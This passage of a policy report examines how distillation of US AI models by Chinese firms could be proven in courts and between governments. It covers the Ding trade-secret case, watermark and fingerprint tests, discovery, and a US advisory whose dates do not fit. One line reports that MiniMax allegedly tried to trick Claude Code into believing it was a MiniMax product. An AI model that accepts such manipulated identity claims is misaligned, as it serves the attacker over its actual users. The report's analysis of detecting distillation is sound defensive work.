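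Google noticed only a later set of uploads, in December 2023. Ding told an investigator that the files were a record of work at Google, and signed a statement that all copies were gone. Later that month, Google learned that Ding had presented to investors in Beijing as chief executive of a Chinese start-up, Zhisuan. It then searched its stored network logs and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Camera footage showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China. The FBI found more than 500 confidential files in Ding's personal account.

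Google's monitoring missed the theft for a year and a half, but Google had kept the logs and could still reconstruct what happened. The evidence of intent came from Ding's own words. In one document sent to Zhisuan's chat group, he wrote of Google's computing platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors didn't have to show that a copy existed or worked.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). The espionage counts also required proof that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. In June, Judge Vince Chhabria found "overwhelming evidence" of intent to benefit Ding and Zhisuan (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). In August, Chhabria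 let the theft counts stand but threw out the espionage counts (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*).

Chhabria wrote that the evidence suggested only that Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" months after the uploads (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)). The logs were proof of what left Google's network and when, but not of whom Ding meant to help. On September 1, Ding was sentenced to one year in prison minus a day and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing.

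### Getting a new test admitted

Logs are a familiar kind of evidence, but a statistical test for distillation would need an expert witness. In US federal courts, the judge decides under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence whether a jury may hear the expert. The side calling the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, what its known or potential error rate is, whether there are standards for carrying it out, and whether scientists generally accept it. A method need not satisfy all of these factors.

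Error rates are easier to establish for randomly drawn secret answers and watermark keys, because an expert can calculate the chance of an accidental match from how they were drawn. A natural fingerprint's error rate depends on which unrelated models someone happened to compare. An expert who relied on the curves from the Pangu dispute would have to explain why twelve models were enough.

Peer review is uneven. Sander and colleagues presented their radioactivity test at NeurIPS, a major peer-reviewed conference, but other researchers have had little time to examine methods published this year. General acceptance is the weakest point. Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning removes a planted fingerprint and whether the Pangu statistic works at all, and opposing lawyers would quote the papers against each other. A protocol the developer wrote down before testing would at least give the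 judge some standards to examine. California's state courts require general acceptance for a new scientific technique, so it is harder to introduce one there.

Once the judge admits the test, the evidence still has to meet the standard of proof. In a civil case, the developer must show that copying is more likely than not. In the earlier sweep example, when one suspect in 1,000 was a student, a flagged model had a 31% chance of being one, which is not enough alone. When one suspect in 100 was a student, the chance was 82%, which could be enough for a civil claim but would leave reasonable doubt in a criminal trial.

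### Showing the test without giving away the key

The accused must be able to check the test, but the developer will want to keep its questions or watermark key secret so it can use them in later cases. US courts deal with similar conflicts through protective orders, which can limit access to a secret to the other side's outside lawyers and experts. If the developer refuses to disclose the secret even under such an order, the court may exclude its evidence. In *United States v. Michaud*, the FBI would not give the defense the full code it had used to identify visitors to a website that hosted child sexual abuse material. The judge excluded the evidence in 2016, and prosecutors later dropped the case rather than disclose the code.

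A developer with many planted pairs can disclose some and keep the rest secret for later cases. If it has 1,024, the defendant's expert could draw 100 at random and try them on the suspect model and on any unrelated models the expert chooses, leaving 924 undisclosed. The expert should make the draw, because the developer could pick pairs it already knew would match. A watermark has only one key at a time, but a developer that replaces its key regularly can disclose an old one. An old key is usually the relevant one, because the student learned from past answers.

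The court also needs to know that nobody altered the evidence. Liu and colleagues say a judge should run the test on both the accuser's model and the suspect's, and confirm that the accuser registered its secret, with a timestamp, before the suspect's maker registered its model. They found no mention of a timestamp in most of the 16 ownership schemes they surveyed.

The tester should take the same care with the suspect model's answers, saving each one with its date, account and settings before the accused hears of the investigation. A company can change or withdraw an API model overnight. Federal rules let a party authenticate a copied file through a certificate showing that its hash matches the original's. But a matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since someone computed the original hash, so an independent witness to the queries would help.

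### Training records

In a US civil suit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery. The student's training data would show whether it contains the developer's answers. Purchase records would show whether the company bought those answers from a reseller, and training code would show whether it used them for training or only for validation. In a dispute over weights, the developer could demand the saved versions of the model from early in training. Someone outside the company can't reliably answer any of these questions.

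A plaintiff normally gets discovery only if its complaint is plausible enough to survive a motion to dismiss. A canary or watermark may be most valuable at this stage, which is where xAI's suit against OpenAI ended. A positive test with a low error rate could help a distillation claim survive the motion even if the test were too new to persuade a jury.

In *The New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI, OpenAI let the newspaper's experts search its training data on dedicated virtual machines. In November 2024, OpenAI engineers accidentally erased search data the experts had stored on one machine, and the experts had to repeat much of their work. Records may also disappear before anyone can search them. In another dispute, OpenAI accused xAI of telling employees to use messaging tools that delete messages automatically, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk’s xAI of Destroying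 Evidence in Court Fight* (2026). US judges can punish a party that destroys evidence it had a duty to keep, in serious cases by telling the jury to assume the evidence was unfavorable.

Training records in China are much harder to obtain. China's Data Security Law forbids organizations there from giving data stored in the country to foreign courts without official approval. A US judge could still rule against a company that refused to produce its records, but the developer could collect only if the company had assets outside China.

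Discovery lets each side request the other's records, so the accused would ask how the accuser got its own training data. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle authors' claims that it had downloaded books from pirate libraries (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*). US courts can refuse an injunction to a plaintiff with "unclean hands", but the misconduct normally has to concern the matter in dispute. How Anthropic obtained books has little to do with how a rival obtained Claude's answers, so the defense would probably fail. The prospect of opening its own records could still discourage a developer from suing.

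### Claims in China and Europe

A Beijing court ruled for a company whose competitor had copied its model's structure and parameters (weights) and used them in a feature that turned pictures into comics. The court treated this as unfair competition, and OECD's *China's First AI Model Infringement Case* (2026) describes the ruling as the first in China to protect a model in this way. A comparison of weights could therefore support a claim in China over a stolen or copied model, but the case did not involve distillation.

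Chinese unfair-competition law might also cover distillation. 叶, 赵 and 陆 (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, write that large-scale scraping of a public platform may be unfair if it effectively replaces the platform's service or free-rides on its data. A revision of the law that took effect in October 2025 also forbids companies from obtaining another company's data by fraud or by getting around technical controls. But a US developer that doesn't sell its model in China would find it hard to show that it lost customers there to a Chinese student model.

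Jenkins sees a trade-secret claim facing the same obstacle in the UK and the EU as in the United States, because thousands of users can see a model's answers. Courts in most of continental Europe also order much less disclosure than US courts, so a developer suing there would depend more on its own logs and on outside tests of the student model.

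## What the evidence is worth between governments

A government can act against a foreign company on weaker evidence than a court would require. The US Entity List, for example, names companies that exporters need a license to supply with controlled technology. US officials can add a company if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that it threatens national security or foreign policy interests. They must have specific facts, but they can keep those facts secret. Secret evidence is much less useful for persuading an ally, a neutral country or the accused state, because none of them has to take the government's word.

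### How company claims became state claims

US officials accused DeepSeek of distillation a year before Anthropic published its counts of the accounts involved in distillation attacks. In January 2025, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Microsoft had noticed suspicious use of OpenAI's API in late 2024, according to Just Security, a website on national-security law. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic described distillation attacks on their own services. In Senate testimony on April 22, the policy researcher Toner (2026) called Anthropic's report the most detailed of the three.

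The next day, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memorandum to federal agencies, *Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models*, also known as NSTM-4. He wrote that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called the memo the first major US response to the companies' complaints. Kratsios promised that the government would share information with AI companies, help them coordinate their defenses, and "explore" ways to hold the foreign actors accountable, but the memo imposed no penalties.

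On April 24, the State Department reportedly told US diplomats to warn foreign governments about distillation and sent a formal message to Beijing, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The cable to diplomats named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies that Anthropic had named in February. The government may have confirmed Anthropic's findings from its own sources or repeated them. Outsiders cannot tell which, so they do not know whether the cable is independent evidence.

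In July, Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop its Kimi K3 model, using "a sophisticated internal platform" that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. Johnson (2026) pointed out in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* that Kratsios gave no details of how the government knew this. Moonshot did not reply to Johnson's request for comment. Fable 5 had come out only in June, so Moonshot would have had a few weeks to use its answers, which is enough time for a late stage of training but not for training a model of K3's size from the beginning.

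The advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI followed on September 8. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report that drew on it. They wrote that federal investigations "have found" that major Chinese developers harvested American models' answers through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. But the agencies relied partly on what AI companies disclosed. For example, the agencies' statement that MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours matches Anthropic's account from February. Someone who counts Anthropic's post, the advisory and the House report as three sources may be counting one observation three times. The committees also received classified briefings and wrote a classified annex, so they may have seen better evidence than they published.

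### What the advisory discloses

The agencies assert that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. They list the US models each company used and the skills it wanted. They say Alibaba distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve coding and customer-service dialogue, among other skills. They also say MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product.

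They give readers little data to check any of this. Their totals are "billions of tokens" and "millions of exchanges", which are vaguer than Anthropic's figures. They cite DeepSeek's technical report for the company's training costs but cite no source for the list of models DeepSeek distilled. They also don't say whether that list comes from traffic records, intelligence or tests of models, so readers have to infer its origin from the details.

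Some details probably came from developers' logs, such as accounts with similar payment information and prompts that ask for hidden reasoning. Others would be hard to find in those logs. According to SecureWorld, the agencies describe StepFun employees sharing pools of accounts, and central software that picks the cheapest route to a US model and strips identifying metadata. API logs would record at most the effects of such software. The skills DeepSeek allegedly distilled include "functional creation optimization", which sounds like the name of an internal project. These details could have come from intelligence, a former employee or documents left exposed.

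There is no sign that tests of Chinese models played a part. SecureWorld's detailed summary mentions no such tests, and Claude's text carried no watermark during the harvesting the agencies describe.

The agencies are more cautious about the Chinese government's role than in their other judgments, writing that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". US intelligence agencies share a scale on which "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%. If the advisory follows that scale, the agencies see a 20% to 45% chance that the Chinese government did not know. The Next Web also points out that being aware of the companies' acts is different from directing them. Under international law, a state is generally responsible for a private company's acts if it instructed, directed or controlled them, but not if it only knew about them.

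### Dates that do not fit

The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve US models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on January 20, 2025. Most of the twelve US models came out after R1.

| Model on the list | Public release | Time after R1's release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Before R1 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 month |
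| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 4 months |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Almost 6 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | Over 6 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Over 6 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 8 months |

The two Gemini 2.5 previews on the list also came out after R1, so at least eight of the twelve models were not yet available when DeepSeek released it. The last three in the table came out after mid-2025, outside the agencies' own period.

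Loose naming may explain part of this. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and updated V3 several times, up to V3.2 in December 2025. If the agencies meant the whole V3 family, DeepSeek could have used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the later versions. But "mid-2025" would then be wrong, and the agencies describe R1 as "released in early 2025". Someone may instead have combined a list of every US model DeepSeek had queried with a sentence about R1 and V3. The document is marked version 1.0, and the agencies do not appear to have corrected or explained the dates.

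A different problem with Moonshot's list is that it includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a license that lets anyone use and modify the model. Moonshot could have run that model on its own computers and trained on its answers without a proxy network or anyone's permission.

DeepSeek may be guilty despite these mistakes, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in late 2024 and a campaign against them would fit what Microsoft reportedly saw. But nobody seems to have checked the list against public release dates, which takes a few minutes, so no single entry is strong evidence that a particular Chinese model learned from a particular American one.

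The dates also weaken the agencies' claim that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure is for the original V3, and most of the listed models came too late to contribute to it. DeepSeek said in its report that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, so it was never the full cost of developing the model.

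### The Chinese replies

The Chinese government responded the day after the advisory. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning had not read the reports but attributed China's progress in AI to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported a fuller reply from the commerce ministry. The ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use. It added that some US companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. It said China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States took action against Chinese companies over distillation.

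The ministry mostly defended distillation itself, which the agencies also call legitimate. The agencies object to using false accounts, evading bans and extracting hidden reasoning. In Xinhua's report of its reply, the ministry does not address any of these. The comparison with US companies is also incomplete, because many Chinese developers publish their weights under licenses that permit further training, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers.

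The six companies did not answer The Next Web's questions, but this is weak evidence of whether the accusations are true, since a company might fear lawsuits or prefer to let its government respond.

### How much of China's progress distillation explains

The agencies infer that distillation is central to the six companies from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of their campaigns, but scale alone cannot show this because the amount of data needed depends on the stage of training. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so 10 billion harvested tokens would be less than 0.1% of that. Later stages, which teach a model to reason and follow instructions, need far less data. DeepSeek reported using about 800,000 examples for one such stage of R1. At an assumed 5,000 tokens each, those examples total 4 billion tokens, so a harvest of 10 billion could have supplied all of them. *From Diagnosis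 to Deterrence*, which favors sanctions, concedes that the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any particular laboratory.

Some of the evidence that distillation plays a large role in China's AI progress is public and does not depend on secret sources or Anthropic's logs. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 that explain how their authors distill leading models, and concludes that the technique has become "essential" to China's rise in AI. These papers show that Chinese researchers use distillation, but not how much it contributed to any one commercial model.

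The effects of making distillation harder may be more informative. Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on better safeguards against distillation. If so, Z.AI had been relying on answers harvested from other models. But this explanation comes from one anonymous person, and on November 23 Z.AI released another model, GLM-5.4, which it says matches models about three to four times its size.

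Access to chips also seems to matter a great deal, because a laboratory that had every answer it wanted from Claude would still need chips to train a model on those answers. The same article reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad. Lawfare attributes a long delay of DeepSeek's V4 to a failed attempt to train it on Huawei's chips, after which DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's.

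### What governments did with the evidence

By early December 2026, the US government had used distillation to justify warnings, advice and proposed laws, but it had cited other grounds for the measures that actually harmed Chinese AI companies.

| Measure | Date | Is distillation the stated reason? | Direct effect on Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum | April 2026 | Yes | None |
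| Bill to identify and sanction distillers | Introduced April 2026 | Yes | None unless it becomes law |
| Alibaba's listing as a "Chinese military company" | June 2026 | No | Restricts business with the Pentagon |
| Advisory naming six companies | September 2026 | Yes | None |
| Rule on remote access to chips | In force November 19, 2026 | No | Requires licenses for large amounts of computing power abroad |
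| Entity listing of an Alibaba subsidiary | November 2026 | No, suspected chip diversion | Requires licenses for controlled technology |

As of June, DeepSeek was not on the Entity List. An interagency panel had approved adding it and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. The panel approved the additions in 2025, Reuters reported, before the White House memo existed. Better evidence of distillation would probably not have changed the outcome, because the obstacle was diplomatic.

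The US added Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore and six companies affiliated with Megaspeed, a data-center operator, to its export blacklist, saying they might divert advanced chips to unauthorized users, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The government had investigated Megaspeed since 2024, requested Nvidia's sales records and inspected a site. A case about chips is easier to document than one about training data, because chip sales produce invoices and shipping papers, and officials can count the chips in a data center.

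The remote-access rule closes a gap in chip controls by covering Chinese companies that rent chips in third countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) does not mention distillation. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from a research institute, had argued that the government should connect chip access and distillation, since distillers also need computing power.

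The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on April 22. The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to determine which companies had attacked US models and which had supplied the fraudulent accounts, and would require it to publish a list of both. A committee of officials would then vote on adding the listed companies to the Entity List, and the president could freeze their property. The process would at least force the government to make findings about individual companies, including how much each relied on distillation.

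Supporters hoped to attach the distillation act to the annual defense bill. By mid-October, the full House and a Senate committee had each passed a version of that bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The distillation act does not appear to have become law by early December. In October, Johnson (2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*) reported on another bipartisan bill, which would have NIST, the federal standards agency, write guidance on distillation attacks.

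US companies already share some information about distillation through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but their lawyers worry that antitrust law may treat exchanges between competitors as collusion. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* proposes a joint statement from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, like the one they issued on cybersecurity in 2014, followed by legal protection from Congress. The September advisory also calls for companies to pool their observations, but SecureWorld notes that the advisory does not specify who should organize this or how the law would protect the participants.

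With China, the evidence may be most useful as a bargaining tool. China's commerce ministry says the two presidents have agreed to a government dialogue on AI, and that China is willing to hold professional discussions. The United States may not need to publish its proof for private talks, because Moonshot knows whether it distilled Claude and Chinese officials can ask it. Public proof matters more for allies deciding whether to act against a reseller, and for companies deciding whether to build on a Chinese model.

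### Proof that exposes its source

Governments face the same difficulty when they blame another state for a cyberattack. In 2015, a UN expert group wrote that accusations against states "should be substantiated", but it set no standard of proof. In 2016, Brian Egan, then the US State Department's legal adviser, said that international law does not oblige a state to reveal its evidence before it responds.

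The attack on Sony Pictures shows how revealing more evidence can help the attackers. In December 2014, the FBI blamed North Korea, citing similarities to earlier malware and network addresses. Some security researchers publicly doubted this. A few weeks later, FBI director James Comey disclosed that the attackers had sometimes failed to hide addresses that only North Koreans used. His disclosure made the accusation more convincing, but it also showed the attackers which mistake to avoid. In 2018, prosecutors published a long criminal complaint that traced the attack through email and social-media accounts.

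Distillers would learn from disclosure in the same way. If Anthropic published the metadata that led it to Moonshot's staff, Moonshot could remove that metadata from future requests. If the US government learned of a company's "internal platform" by getting into the company's network, publishing a description of the platform might be enough to end that access.

Accusations of hacking have an advantage over accusations of distillation because many victims can check part of the evidence themselves. When CISA and its partners warned of Chinese intrusions in August 2025, they urged organizations to search their own systems for signs of compromise. A telephone company in a neutral country could do this and form its own view. But a neutral government has none of the records of distillation, which are held by a few American developers that compete with the accused, the cloud platforms and resellers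 that carried the requests, and the accused companies.

### A test that a neutral party could repeat

A watermark test could partly solve this problem, because the evidence would be in the Chinese model, where others could look for it. The decoy-key test comes closest to what governments would need, because the tester never receives the developer's keys. It also reveals nothing about an informant or how the developer recognized fraudulent accounts.

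Both governments would have to accept the tester, which could be an institute in a third country, or an American and a Chinese laboratory that each ran the test separately. The developer would have to publish a hash of its key before the harvesting began, and both governments would have to agree on the control models and the threshold in advance.

Many Chinese models would be relatively easy to test because their weights are public, and an accused company cannot quietly change a file that others have already downloaded. Moonshot, for example, describes Kimi K3 as an open model.

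A government considering sanctions might want a false-positive rate as low as 1 in 100,000. That would take about 100,000 keys, which a developer could prepare in about 19 days on 100 data-center chips. A large developer could easily afford this, but researchers would also have to confirm the rate on many more unrelated models.

Such a test could not settle the advisory's claims about Claude, because the harvesting the advisory describes happened before Claude's output was watermarked. For later models, the test would not show how the text reached the student, because Claude's present watermark does not identify the customer. Anthropic could address this by using a separate key for a group of accounts it suspects. A match with that key would connect the student to those accounts.

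A match would not show that the Chinese government knew about the distillation, and it would not contradict the commerce ministry's main argument that distillation is normal. The ministry might still have a reason to accept the procedure, because the same test could check the ministry's claim that American companies distill Chinese models if Chinese developers watermarked their models' text.
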